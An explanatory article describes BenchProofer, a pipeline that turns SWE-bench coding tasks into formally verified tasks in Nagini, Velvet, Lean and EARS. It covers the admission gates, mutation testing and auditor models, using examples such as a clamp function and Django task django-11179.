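# BenchProofer: Amazon's tool for turning coding benchmarks into formally verified tasks

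## What BenchProofer is and the ideas it uses

BenchProofer is a software pipeline for building benchmarks, the shared sets of problems developers use to measure and compare AI coding systems. Most coding benchmarks grade an answer by running it on example inputs. BenchProofer starts from a problem with a known correct solution. It adds a mathematical statement of what any solution must do and a computer-checked proof that a version of the known solution does it on every permitted input.

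Researchers at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, developed the pipeline with colleagues at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They described it in a paper in September 2026. Amazon presented it as an open-source tool on 16 November in a post on its research blog, *BenchProofer* (Amazon Science, 2026).

The researchers promised to release the pipeline and SWE-Proof, the benchmark they built with it from two existing ones. Everything they wrote themselves, including the pipeline's code, the scripts for evaluating AI systems, and the mathematical statements and proofs, carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and change it with few conditions. The licence does not cover the problem texts and fixes, which come from the older benchmarks and originally from open-source projects with their own licences. Rechecking every proof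 in the release takes about 8.4 hours of computing and does not require access to an AI model.

Amazon Science says the tool turns "existing test suites into sets of formal-verification tasks", but BenchProofer also needs a known correct patch (a set of changes to a program's code) for each coding task. The pipeline can run the patched program on any input and compare results, while the tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose to write down. The patch must pass those tests before the pipeline will rely on it. BenchProofer can't be used on a bug that nobody has fixed yet, because there is no correct patch to start from.

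### How a benchmark grades code with tests

Most of the tasks in SWE-Proof come from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for soundness, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) dates this selection to August 2024. The full SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The project's developers resolved the issue by changing the code and the tests together, and that change is the task's ground-truth patch.

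One of the 500, django-11179, concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object from its database, Django normally clears the identifier on the copy in memory. Django uses a faster route to delete a single object that nothing else depends on, and that route left the identifier in place. The change requested in the issue is to clear it on both routes, and the developers' patch is one line long.

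An AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) receives the text of the issue and the repository, the project's full code, as it was before the fix. Epoch AI notes that it gets nothing else. The agent can run the tests already in the repository, but it never sees the hidden tests used for grading. When it submits a patch, the grading program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the hidden tests, which fall into two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must now pass, which is the evidence that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass, which guards against patches that break existing behavior. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes both groups. *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' page for a newer benchmark with much larger patches, gives the same two conditions.

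The median task in SWE-bench Verified has 50 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the agent fixed the bug.

The fixes are small. The median ground-truth patch adds four lines and removes two, and 429 of the 500 patches change only one file. The benchmark labels 455 of the tasks as taking a developer under an hour. Nearly half of the 500 tasks, 231, come from Django. The collection is therefore a rather narrow sample of programming work, but it suits formal proof well because a mathematical statement can capture the changed behaviour without describing the whole project.

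OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing flawed tests and tasks that had leaked into models' training data. BenchProofer addresses the flawed tests but does less about the leakage, because SWE-Proof reproduces the original issues, starting code and patches byte for byte. A model that has memorised a fix can still use it there.

### What three tests can miss

The weakness of grading by tests shows up even in a function as small as `clamp`, which forces a number x into the range from lo to hi. If x lies below the range, the answer is lo. If x lies above it, the answer is hi, and otherwise x comes back unchanged. This version has a mistake in its first comparison:

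```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < 0:          # should be: x < lo
        return lo
    if x > hi:
        return hi
    return x
```

A programmer might try it on one number inside the range, one below and one above:

```python
clamp(5, 0, 10)  == 5
clamp(-3, 0, 10) == 0
clamp(12, 0, 10) == 10
```

The function passes all three tests, which are sensible and together exercise every line of the code. But each test uses a range that begins at 0, where the wrong comparison happens to give the same result as the right one. On `clamp(2, 5, 10)` the function returns 2, which is outside the range. A fourth test would expose this mistake, but other mistakes would still go undetected. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that a finite set of tests cannot separate correct code from merely plausible code, and that benchmarks should grade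 by proof instead.

### Specifications and how a program proves them

Formal verification replaces the examples with a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do on every permitted input. It has two parts. The precondition fixes which inputs are permitted. For `clamp` it is lo ≤ hi, since no number lies in a range that ends before it begins. The postcondition fixes what must be true of the result, here called r:

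- if x < lo, then r = lo
- if x > hi, then r = hi
- if lo ≤ x ≤ hi, then r = x

Code is correct with respect to this specification if the result satisfies all three lines for every x, lo and hi that satisfy the precondition. With x = 2 and the range 5 to 10, the faulty `clamp` breaks the first line because r should be 5. With x = −3 and the range −5 to 10, it breaks the third because it returns −5, when −3 is inside the range and should be returned unchanged.

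A verifier is a program that checks mathematically whether code meets a specification, so nobody has to think of these inputs in advance. It follows each path through the function and works out what has to be true there. The faulty version reaches its last line, `return x`, only when 0 ≤ x ≤ hi. That result is right only if x is at least lo, so the verifier has to show that lo ≤ hi and 0 ≤ x ≤ hi together rule out x < lo.

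Many verifiers pass such questions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically decides logical formulas about numbers, lists and similar objects. The solver usually searches for values that violate the property to be proved. Here it looks for values with lo ≤ hi, 0 ≤ x ≤ hi and x < lo. One such counterexample is x = 2, lo = 5, hi = 10, so verification fails. Once the programmer corrects the first comparison to x < lo, the function reaches its last line only when x ≥ lo. No x is both at least lo and less than lo, so this path is proved correct for infinitely many inputs at once. The other two paths are proved in the same way. On harder formulas a solver may run out of time, in which case the verifier has shown neither that the property holds nor that it fails.

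A verifier cannot check every path through a loop that may run any number of times, so the proof uses mathematical induction. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. If a function goes through a list and clamps each number in turn, a suitable invariant is "after k rounds, the first k numbers in the output are the clamped versions of the first k numbers in the input". For k = 0 there is nothing to check. If the statement holds after k rounds, one more round extends it to k + 1. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers the entire output, as the postcondition requires.

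Somebody usually has to supply the loop invariant, and finding one can be the hardest part of verification. In Nagini, a Python verifier that BenchProofer uses, 264 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks required at least one invariant. Proving that a loop stops takes a separate argument, typically based on a quantity that shrinks with each iteration and cannot go below zero.

With a proof assistant, by contrast, a person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, often with automatic help for the routine steps, and the assistant checks that every step follows from the ones before. The best known today is Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.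 Mathematicians now depend on Lean for proofs that no person could read through. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean code. BenchProofer works with both Lean and tools that use SMT solvers.

Neither kind of tool can check whether a specification describes the intended behavior. If the postcondition of `clamp` required only that r lie between lo and hi, a function that always returns lo would satisfy it, and the proof would be valid. An overly strict precondition can also let wrong code pass. If it permitted only ranges that start at 0, the faulty `clamp` would verify, because the precondition would exclude the inputs on which it fails. A reader can spot such gaps in a five-line function, but BenchProofer's specification files are typically 100 to 150 lines long, and language models write them. This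 is why so much of the pipeline's work goes into trying to refute its own output. Most of the 3.54 million lines of text that SWE-Proof holds for the SWE-bench Verified tasks are refutation attempts and records of their outcomes.

### How the pipeline builds a task

For each task, language models with full access to the ground-truth patch first write a specification of the behaviour that the patch changes. In django-11179, the central requirement is that a successful deletion clears the identifier in memory. The changed code also calls a routine, which the patch leaves alone, that removes a row from the database. Proving that routine correct would require formalising the database software behind it, so the pipeline may instead adopt an axiom, an unproved assumption that covers only what the proof needs. One axiom for this task includes the assumption that the routine never reports a negative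 number of removed rows. The models then rewrite the fix in the language of the specification to produce the reference implementation, which the verifier must accept. They also rewrite the original buggy code, which the verifier must reject, because a specification that the bug satisfies is useless for grading. Next, language models acting as auditors try to refute the result. An auditor might look for a wrong implementation that still verifies, or for an input on which the real database routine contradicts its axiom. The pipeline determines whether such an attack succeeds by running the verifier, the project's real code or the task's tests, rather than relying on the auditor's opinion. It admits the task to the benchmark only if the specification and its axioms withstand these attacks.

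## The four languages the specifications are written in

BenchProofer builds every task four times, once for each backend, meaning a specification language and its way of checking code. Nagini, Velvet and Lean all end in a machine-checked proof, while EARS is structured English with nothing to run. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the pipeline, treats the four versions as different specifications of a task because they often require different things of the code.

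### Nagini

A Nagini specification is Python code with the preconditions and postconditions written inside the function. With its mistake corrected, `clamp` looks like this:

```python
def clamp(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) -> int:
    Requires(lo <= hi)
    Ensures(Implies(x < lo, Result() == lo))
    Ensures(Implies(x > hi, Result() == hi))
    Ensures(Implies(lo <= x and x <= hi, Result() == x))
    if x < lo:
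        return lo
    if x > hi:
        return hi
    return x
```

In Nagini, `Requires` introduces a precondition, `Ensures` a postcondition, and `Result()` stands for the returned value. Nagini translates the file into an intermediate language designed for verification, and then into formulas for an SMT solver. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the translation, the software that processes the intermediate language, and the solver. But the code stays close to the original. Without the contracts, it is ordinary Python that BenchProofer can run beside the project's own function to compare results.

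`clamp` only computes a number, but many fixes change an object that other parts of the program also use. Nagini tracks such changes with permissions. Code may write to a field (a named piece of data inside an object) only while it holds full permission to that field, but it can read the field with only a fraction of that permission. If a function keeps its permission while it calls another function, the verifier can conclude that the call did not change the field.

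A contract must also hold permission for every field it mentions, which makes Nagini laborious to write. In one evaluation run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own Nagini specification for django-11179. It had the correct one-line fix by its second step, but the verifier then rejected the specification twice. The specification included a claim about the object's initial identifier, and the contract granted permission to read that identifier in the wrong place. The model dropped the claim, which the issue did not require, and the third attempt passed.

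Nagini has a separate kind of postcondition for calls that end in an exception, so a specification can require that a failed operation leaves an object unchanged. In 443 of the 500 files for SWE-bench Verified, the specification also includes a decreasing quantity used to prove that a function terminates. Without this quantity, Nagini would accept a function that never returns, because its postconditions apply only to calls that finish.

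### Velvet

Velvet is a small programming language inside Lean for programs that run commands in sequence and change variables. Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues designed it to combine automatic proofs by SMT solvers with proofs that a person completes in Lean (*Velvet*, 2026). A Velvet specification declares a method, marks the parameters that the method may change, and lists the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. It ends with an instruction to prove the method correct. Velvet generates the formulas that have to hold and passes them to solvers, which are cvc5 and z3 according to the project's code page (VERSE lab, *Velvet*).

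*Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (2026) describes how the framework underneath Velvet automatically derives a sound procedure for producing those formulas. Ma and colleagues still list three things to trust: the definition of what Velvet programs mean, the command that runs the automatic proof, and the solver. They also write that nothing can be done under Nagini or Velvet when the solver times out. For Velvet, this limit comes from how they use it, because VERSE lab offers manual proof in Lean for that case. The Velvet files in SWE-Proof contain a median of four lines of proof, so the solver does nearly all the proving.

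### Lean

In the Lean backend, the specification is a statement about inputs and outputs, and the implementation is a function. A theorem connects them. For `clamp`, the specification and the theorem, without its proof, could be:

```lean
def clampSpec (x lo hi r : Int) : Prop :=
  (x < lo → r = lo) ∧ (x > hi → r = hi) ∧ (lo ≤ x ∧ x ≤ hi → r = x)

theorem clamp_correct (x lo hi : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
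    clampSpec x lo hi (clamp x lo hi)
```

An AI agent writes the proof, typically about 13 lines, and can use results from Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody needs to trust the agent or a solver. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word `sorry`, but no proof in SWE-Proof contains one. An audit found that the theorems depend on Lean's three standard axioms and eleven assumptions specific to particular tasks.

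Lean has no built-in way to represent objects that change, so a method that modifies an object has to be rewritten as a function that takes the old value and returns a new one. Ma and colleagues call this the hard part of writing the Lean versions. The specification often has to include the calling code as well, because the caller owns the data.

### EARS

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, restricts English to a few sentence patterns. One requirement for `clamp` would be "WHEN x is below lo, THEN the function SHALL return lo." Other patterns cover requirements that always apply, those that deal with unwanted conditions, and those that apply while a state lasts. The average EARS document in SWE-Proof has 3.7 requirements, divided into 14.7 acceptance criteria.

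The researchers included EARS because a formal specification is also a very good description of the problem. If an agent fixes more bugs after receiving a Lean specification, the cause might be the proof checking or just the clearer description. An agent with an EARS document gets the description but can't verify its work against it.

The comparison is imperfect because the EARS documents tend to cover more behaviour than the formal versions. Adding an English sentence that requires some other feature to keep working is easy, but writing the same requirement in a formal language means modelling that feature first.

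### One fix in four versions

django-11179 is a one-line fix to Django's fast deletion route. Its hidden tests check that the object's identifier is gone, that the reported number of deleted rows is unchanged, and that the fast route still sends exactly one database query.

The Nagini specification, the most intricate of the four, describes a function that removes one object through a database connection. The function starts with an entitlement to send one removal statement. The axiom for the removal routine uses up this entitlement and returns one of two receipts. One receipt records that the database carried out the removal, with the identifier and the row count, and the other records a refusal. The entitlement and receipts exist only in the proof, and no implementation can forge them. After a successful removal, the function must hold a receipt for the identifier the object had at the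 start and for exactly the row count the function returns. The object's identifier must be empty after a successful removal and unchanged after a refusal.

This machinery exists because an auditor found that an earlier version accepted code that ignored the count from the removal statement and instead returned the database's own report of the last removal. Real code would need a second query to get that report. The current contract gives code no permission to read the database's records, so such code no longer verifies.

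The Velvet specification leaves out the database. The number of removed rows is an input, and two postconditions require the method to clear the identifier and report that same number. Without the second postcondition, the method could report any number.

The Lean specification covers a whole deletion job of grouped records. Every identifier in every group must end up empty, on both the general and fast routes. The reported count must equal one of two input numbers, depending on the route. The EARS document is even broader, and its thirteen criteria also cover the notifications Django sends before and after a deletion.

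| Does the specification require that… | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a successful deletion clears the identifier? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the identifier survives if the database refuses? | yes | no | no | yes |
| the reported count is right? | must come from this removal | must equal an input | must equal one of two inputs | must be as before the fix |
| the fix adds no database query? | in effect, through permissions | no | no | yes |
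| the general route clears identifiers too? | no | no | yes | yes |
| the code clears the real key, whatever its name? | no | no | no | yes |

All four specifications reject the original bug, but code that satisfies one may violate another. The Nagini specification rejects a patch that clears the identifier before contacting the database and does not restore it after a refusal. The Velvet specification cannot exclude this patch, because its method receives the row count at the start and no refusal can occur. A patch that handles single objects correctly but stops clearing identifiers when a program deletes several objects at once would satisfy the Nagini specification, which covers one object, but violate the Lean one.

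A Django model can also give its primary key a name other than `id`. Code that always cleared `id` would be wrong for such a model. Only the EARS version has a criterion against this mistake. The formal versions could not expose it because each represents the key as a single field.

However, the EARS document, read literally, rules out a correct patch because it requires the identifier to be cleared after the deletion. One auditor wrote an implementation that clears the identifier first and restores it if the database refuses the deletion. Nagini accepts this implementation, and as a real patch it passes all the hidden tests.

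The formal versions usually place the change in the same location. Ma and colleagues could compare locations for 289 tasks, and for 244 of them all three versions model exactly the same files.

### Length, checking time and difficulty

The first four rows of this table describe the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks as released. The last row comes from runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 was told which functions to change and had to write a specification, a verified implementation and a patch.

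| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length (lines) | 151 | 100 | 107 | 106 |
| Mean checking time (seconds) | 25.8 | 6.0 | 10.5 | – |
| Slowest check (seconds) | 288.6 | 33.7 | 84.9 | – |
| Axioms about unchanged functions | 264 | 80 | 3 | – |
| Agent's verifier calls that succeeded | 35% | 17% | 60% | – |

Nagini files are long and slow to check because they describe changing objects in detail. They average 12.9 postconditions, while a typical Velvet file has one method with two or three. Patch size matters less. SWE-bench Pro patches change about ten times as many lines, but the mean checking time drops to 3.6 seconds under Velvet and 4.6 under Lean because those specifications are more abstract. Under Nagini it rises slightly, to 29.4 seconds.

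Velvet is the fastest to check but was the hardest for the agent to satisfy. The agent called the verifier 8.9 times per task under Velvet, 4.0 under Nagini and 2.1 under Lean. Ma and colleagues think this is because Lean's error messages list the statements that remain unproved, while Velvet's often report only that the solver's search did not finish. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the messages. They also write that the order of difficulty matches the order of checking times, which is inconsistent with their own figures. The checking times cover only successful checks, so they leave out the failed attempts that add to the agent's work under Velvet. The agent's final scores under the three formal backends were still close.

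### Why Nagini needs 264 axioms and Lean needs 3

Most of the difference comes from how each backend treats functions that the fix calls but does not change. Nagini files often assume a contract for such a function, as they do for Django's removal routine. The call stays in the specification, so a postcondition can require that it happened once and for the right row. But the proof then depends on an assumption that could be false or too strong. The axiom for the removal routine does not specify when the database refuses a removal. If it did, a wrong implementation could behave differently in just those cases and still verify.

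Velvet files often take the result of a function call as a parameter, like the row count in django-11179. The proof holds for any value of that parameter, so it needs no assumption. But the specification then leaves out the call itself, so the Velvet version of django-11179 doesn't require the code to delete a row.

A Lean theorem can treat a function as a variable and so cover every function that might take its place. For example, Django uses an unchanged check to decide whether an object qualifies for the fast route. The Lean theorem holds for every possible check, so it requires no assumptions about the real one.

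This works only if the fix is correct whatever the function does. In matplotlib-24177, a task from a plotting library, part of a histogram was cut off because the program computed the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The corrected code calls an unchanged sampling function in a mode that keeps every point. A theorem about all possible sampling functions would be false, since some drop the outermost point. The Lean version therefore includes an axiom stating that this mode returns exactly the original points, in order.

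Lean can often avoid the problem by using Mathlib to define the unchanged function in full. Nagini files also do this where possible, and 362 of them fully model at least one such function. Anything the Nagini language cannot express has to become an axiom. Across the three formal backends, 350 of the 500 tasks need no axiom in any version.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each language can express. But in django-11179, the Lean version also avoids an axiom about the removal by taking the row counts as inputs, so it places weaker requirements on the code than the Nagini version does. Fewer axioms leave less to take on trust, but they can also mean that the specification covers less.

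### Strings and real numbers

All four languages describe the values a program computes, so none can express a change that only renames or moves code. Text and decimal numbers are also hard to represent. Each file records how it represents them, because this limits what its postconditions can express.

In 144 Nagini files, a string is a sequence of code points, the integers that computers use for characters. The Django task django-16667, for example, fixes a date form that crashed on very large years. The corrected code must return the text "0-0-0", which the specification can require as the numbers 48, 45, 48, 45, 48. In 91 files, a single token stands for the whole string. Tokens show whether two strings are equal, but a postcondition can't use them to require that a string starts with a slash or contains no spaces. A further 186 files treat text as opaque because the tested behaviour does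 not depend on it, so a patch could garble the text and still meet the specification. The Lean-based backends have a proper character type, and 140 of their files represent strings as lists of characters.

Python stores decimal numbers with limited precision, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The verifiers mostly work with exact numbers. Fractions are used in 43 files in the Lean-based backends, and 11 Nagini files use an encoding of the real numbers. In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.3, so a proof about fractions does not cover rounding errors. Rounding errors hardly matter in matplotlib-24177, where the modelled code compares coordinates and never adds them, but they would matter in code that adds up thousands of measurements.

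Python also has a value for infinity, which is neither a fraction nor a real number. The fix for scikit-learn-26194, a task from a machine-learning library, puts infinity at the front of a list of thresholds. The Nagini specification introduces a property called "is positive infinity" without defining it, and assumes that one special value has it. The original code put the largest threshold plus one there instead, and the verifier rejects that code because it cannot prove that this number has the property. The specification omits the fact that infinity is greater than every other number, so a proof that needed to compare it with the other thresholds would fail.

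## The checks a task must pass before it is admitted

A proof can be valid even if its specification describes the wrong thing, so BenchProofer admits a finished task to the benchmark only if it passes thirteen checks, called gates. It checks each backend's version of a task separately. Ma and colleagues started with 3,064 versions: 2,000 from the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 1,064 from the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They admitted 2,996, and all the rejected versions came from SWE-bench Pro.

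A version that fails a gate goes back to the construction stage where the mistake arose. If an auditor finds a wrong program that satisfies the specification, the models have to re-examine what the specification describes. Adding a precondition to exclude the counterexample would be quicker, but each such repair would leave the specification covering less of the task.

Not every gate applies to every version. EARS documents have no verifier, and some versions have no axioms to test. The pipeline records these gates as inapplicable rather than passed, so the totals below differ by gate.

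### The fix must verify and the bug must not

At the verification gate, the verifier must accept the specification, its axioms and the reference implementation together. A failure can mean that the models rewrote the fix incorrectly, that the specification is too strict, or that the proof is incomplete. The gate applied to 2,233 versions, and every admitted version with a verifier passed it.

If a specification's preconditions contradict each other, the verifier will accept any program. For example, if the specification of `clamp` required both lo ≤ hi and lo > hi, no input would meet both conditions, and even the faulty program would verify. To rule this out, the pipeline copies the reference implementation and inserts a false claim into the copy just before the function returns. The verifier must reject this copy. If it accepts the copy, it has proved that no permitted input reaches that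 point, so the original proof doesn't show that the implementation is correct.

The pre-fix implementation, which is the buggy code rewritten in the backend's language, must then fail to verify under the same specification. When a patch repairs several independent faults, each fault gets its own pre-fix implementation, because a specification might catch one fault and miss another. The SWE-bench Verified tasks have 600 pre-fix implementations under Nagini, 569 under Velvet and 540 under Lean, and all 1,709 failed to verify. For django-11179, the buggy program leaves out the line that clears the identifier, and Nagini reports that the postcondition about the identifier might not hold.

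This gate is reliable only if the model rewrites the bug accurately. On one SWE-bench Pro task, versions in two backends passed even though their pre-fix implementations returned values the project's old code never produces. The real code computed the same results before and after the patch, so the specifications were rejecting a bug that did not exist. Ma and colleagues withdrew both versions.

A related check requires that an implementation mirroring the ground-truth patch also verifies and that the pre-fix implementations still fail. This would catch a specification that fits only the models' own way of writing the fix.

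### Small changes to the correct code

The mutation gate checks whether the specification excludes errors other than the original bug. A program makes many copies of the reference implementation, called mutants, and changes one operator in each. In `clamp`, it might change `x > hi` to `x < hi`. The specification stays the same, so the verifier should reject the mutant. If the verifier accepts it, the specification may be too loose to exclude the change.

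| Backend | Mutants | Rejected | Accepted | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 8,973 | 8,713 | 177 | 83 |
| Velvet | 7,847 | 7,837 | 10 | 0 |
| Lean | 8,637 | 8,613 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 25,457 | 25,163 | 211 | 83 |

The verifiers failed to reject 294 mutants, but Ma and colleagues count only 211 survivors, meaning mutants that verified. The other 83 all come from Nagini. They may be cases where the solver timed out or Nagini could not translate the program, but Ma and colleagues do not explain them. The published rejection rate of 99.17% leaves out these 83. Including them lowers the rate to 98.85%.

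A surviving mutant does not always expose a flaw. If a mutant changes `x < lo` in `clamp` to `x <= lo`, the two versions take different paths only when x equals lo, and both then return the same number. The mutant is correct, so the verifier should accept it. Other mutants change something the specification deliberately leaves open, such as a field that no postcondition mentions.

For this reason, the gate requires a version to reject only 80% of its mutants, though 1,996 of the 2,133 versions tested reject all of them. Nagini has the most surviving mutants. The researchers attribute this to its specifications of objects that change, which leave more of the code unconstrained than Velvet and Lean specifications do. In Velvet and Lean, nearly every operation contributes to the result.

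The rejection rate can also make a specification look stronger than it is. A verifier rejects any program it can't prove correct, and a harmless change may break a Lean proof that an agent wrote for the original code. Some of the 25,163 rejected mutants could therefore be correct programs.

In 116 versions, the reference implementation had no operator to change. The Nagini version of django-11179 is one of them, because its implementation only calls the removal routine, clears the identifier and returns the count. These versions depend more on the pre-fix implementation and on deliberately wrong programs that auditors write.

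### Loopholes in the files and the hidden tests

A further gate searches each version for constructs that would let code pass without a real proof, such as `sorry` in Lean. Nagini has a marker that makes it accept a function's contract without proof, which the pipeline allows only for axioms. In Velvet, the gate checks that the instruction to prove termination is present. Files may import only from a fixed list of modules. Another gate confirms that the issue text, starting code, patch and tests are byte-identical to those in the source benchmark, so nobody can make a task easier by editing it.

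The ground-truth patch must also pass the task's hidden tests. The pipeline applies it to the original code inside the task's official container, an isolated environment with the software versions the project needs. If the patch fails, the task was already broken in the source benchmark. All 3,001 versions subject to this check passed. Twenty-three needed more than one attempt because the projects' own tests gave inconsistent results, and the release flags these versions.

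Passing this gate shows that the patch and the tests are consistent with each other, but they may both conflict with the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes tests in the original SWE-bench that were unrelated to the issue or so specific that they rejected correct solutions. Human review for SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove such tasks. SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an OpenLibrary task from OpenAI's review whose description called for one space where the hidden test required two. A ground-truth patch that produces two spaces passes that test, so BenchProofer's gate cannot detect the conflict.

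### Running the real project

Two gates compare the formal files with the project's working code. One of them tests the axioms.

The models revise each axiom until it passes two checks. In the first, a fuzzer runs the real function on large numbers of generated inputs and looks for a result that contradicts the axiom, which would show that the axiom is false. In the second, the verifier tries to complete the proof using the axiom. If the proof remains incomplete, the axiom is too weak.

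At the gate, independent auditors look for new inputs that might break the axiom, and the pipeline runs the real function on them in the task's container. The gate rejects the axiom if any result contradicts it. It also rejects any axiom about a function that the patch changes, because such an axiom could assume the corrected behaviour, and the proof would then depend on the fix it is supposed to check.

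The tests recorded 25.7 million observations across both benchmarks, and none contradicted an axiom in an admitted version. The observations are spread very unevenly across axioms. The axiom about Django's removal routine has 93, which cover existing rows, missing rows, and the largest and smallest identifiers allowed. The inputs for two assumptions about infinity in scikit-learn-26194 included boundary values, data from the task's own tests and 5,000 generated cases.

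The other check compares the reference implementation with the patched function in the project. The proof covers the rewritten code in the reference implementation, so it is useful for the benchmark only if the real patch behaves the same way. A test program generates inputs, runs both on them and compares the results. Any difference sends the version back.

The 2,093 comparisons, which covered about 188 million inputs, found no disagreements. Ma and colleagues describe a minimum of 100,000 inputs per version, although only 1,461 of the recorded results individually show that many. The Nagini version of django-11179 was tested on exactly 100,000 inputs. The database refused the deletion in 33,217 of those runs, so the comparison covered refusals as well as ordinary deletions.

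These results are stronger for Nagini than for the other two formal backends, because with Nagini the pipeline runs the same Python code that it verified. For Velvet and Lean, a model first translates the implementation into Python, and the pipeline runs the translation. About two thirds of the comparisons use translated code.

Translating the Lean code into Python can hide a mistake. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0, while Python gives −2. Suppose the project's function returns −2 and the verified Lean function returns 0. If the model copies the subtraction into Python unchanged, the translation also returns −2, and the comparison finds no disagreement even though the verified Lean code is wrong. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link in their guarantee.

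### Four auditors with different assignments

The remaining gates check what a verifier can't, such as whether a specification matches an issue written in English. Four language models act as auditors, each instructed to find one kind of fault. They work separately from the models that built the task, because the specification those models wrote is already based on one reading of the issue. The auditors also don't receive the ground-truth patch, because a model that has seen the fix can't judge whether the specification gives it away.

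| Role | What the auditor works from | What it tries to find | No fault found | Faults | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | the record that matches the reference implementation to the patch | a step where the two behave differently | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength | the specification without its implementation, the repository and the verifier | a wrong program that verifies | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
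| Faithfulness | the specification and the issue | a situation in which they disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | only what an agent under evaluation would receive | the fix itself | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

The fidelity auditor reads a list that pairs each operation in the reference implementation with one in the patch. Each step must either repeat the patch exactly, replace a data type with one that the verifier can handle (such as a matrix row with a sequence of integers), or replace a call to an unchanged function with that function's axiom. Anything else could make the proof irrelevant to the real code. This auditor does not receive the patch as a file, but it still learns a good deal about the fix because the list describes the patch operation by operation.

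An auditor's objection can fail a version only after a check confirms it. A supposedly wrong program from the strength auditor counts as a counterexample only if the verifier accepts it. The pipeline checks any alleged mismatch against the repository. If the disclosure auditor guesses at the fix, a separate process compares the guess with the ground-truth patch.

This rule prevents false alarms but doesn't catch faults that an auditor overlooks. That makes the faithfulness results the least reassuring, because running code can confirm a specific disagreement once somebody has described it but can't rule out a requirement in an English bug report that everyone missed. The number of faults is also low partly because the models revised a specification whenever an earlier attack succeeded. Still, the auditors can find faults, since the same kind of audit rejects between a third and two thirds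 of the specifications that agents write on their own.

The specification view should also reveal no more about the fix than the issue does, because some evaluation runs give it to the agent. This view contains the specification and axioms but not the reference implementation. A simple text search looks for file paths and names from the patch, and the auditor then tries to work out the fix from the meaning of what is left.

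Sometimes a specification has to reveal the fix. The issue behind scikit-learn-26194 proposes capping the thresholds at 1 and never mentions infinity, which the hidden tests require as the first threshold. The specification has to include this value, even though doing so reveals what to write, because otherwise it would accept code that fails the tests. Ma and colleagues keep such tasks and mark them so that users can exclude them. The exception covers 76 versions across the two benchmarks.

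### 23,482 programs with known answers

When an attack succeeds, the auditor's program becomes a permanent test of the specification. Auditors also write other programs, each with a label that records whether the verifier should accept it. Both benchmarks together have 23,482 of them, typically 9 to 11 for each version with a verifier. They fall into three groups:

- 2,368 follow the way the task's own tests use the code, and the verifier must accept them. If a specification of `clamp` allowed only ranges that start at 0, a program for the range −5 to 10 would fail here, which would show that the precondition is too strict.
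- 5,486 are correct programs that differ from the reference implementation. For `clamp`, one could be `max(lo, min(x, hi))`. A specification that rejects it demands one particular way of writing the answer.
- 15,628 are wrong programs, including the original bugs and near misses. A version of `clamp` that always returns lo would belong here.

Ma and colleagues also count the verifier's rejection of a wrong program only if the error it reports concerns the intended property. The verifier may reject a program only because a loop invariant is missing, which doesn't show whether the specification rules that program out. Under Velvet and Lean, each wrong program comes with an input on which it violates the specification. The pipeline confirms the violation and checks that the reference implementation handles that input correctly.

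All 23,482 programs received the expected verdict. A task is admitted only if its programs do, so the perfect score does not measure how many wrong programs a new attacker might get past the specifications. The release includes the programs, and anyone can add more.

### Twenty attacks on a one-line fix

The strength auditor submitted twenty programs against the Nagini specification of django-11179. The specification allows the function one removal statement and requires it to clear the object's identifier after a successful removal.

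One program clears the identifier only if it is not zero. In simplified form:

```python
count = remove_rows(db, instance.pk)
if instance.pk != 0:
    instance.pk = None
return count
```

A test that deletes an object with identifier 7 would pass. But the specification covers every 64-bit identifier, and the verifier rejects the program because the function returns without clearing the identifier when it is 0.

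Another program tries again if the database refuses the removal:

```python
try:
    count = remove_rows(db, instance.pk)
except RemovalRefused:
    count = remove_rows(db, instance.pk)
instance.pk = None
return count
```

The first call uses up the entitlement whether or not the database removes the row. The second call requires an entitlement the function no longer has, so the program does not verify. The specification can limit the function to one statement without describing when or why the database refuses.

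A third program returns the database's tally of removals instead of the count from the removal statement. The verifier rejects it because the current specification does not allow code to read the database's records.

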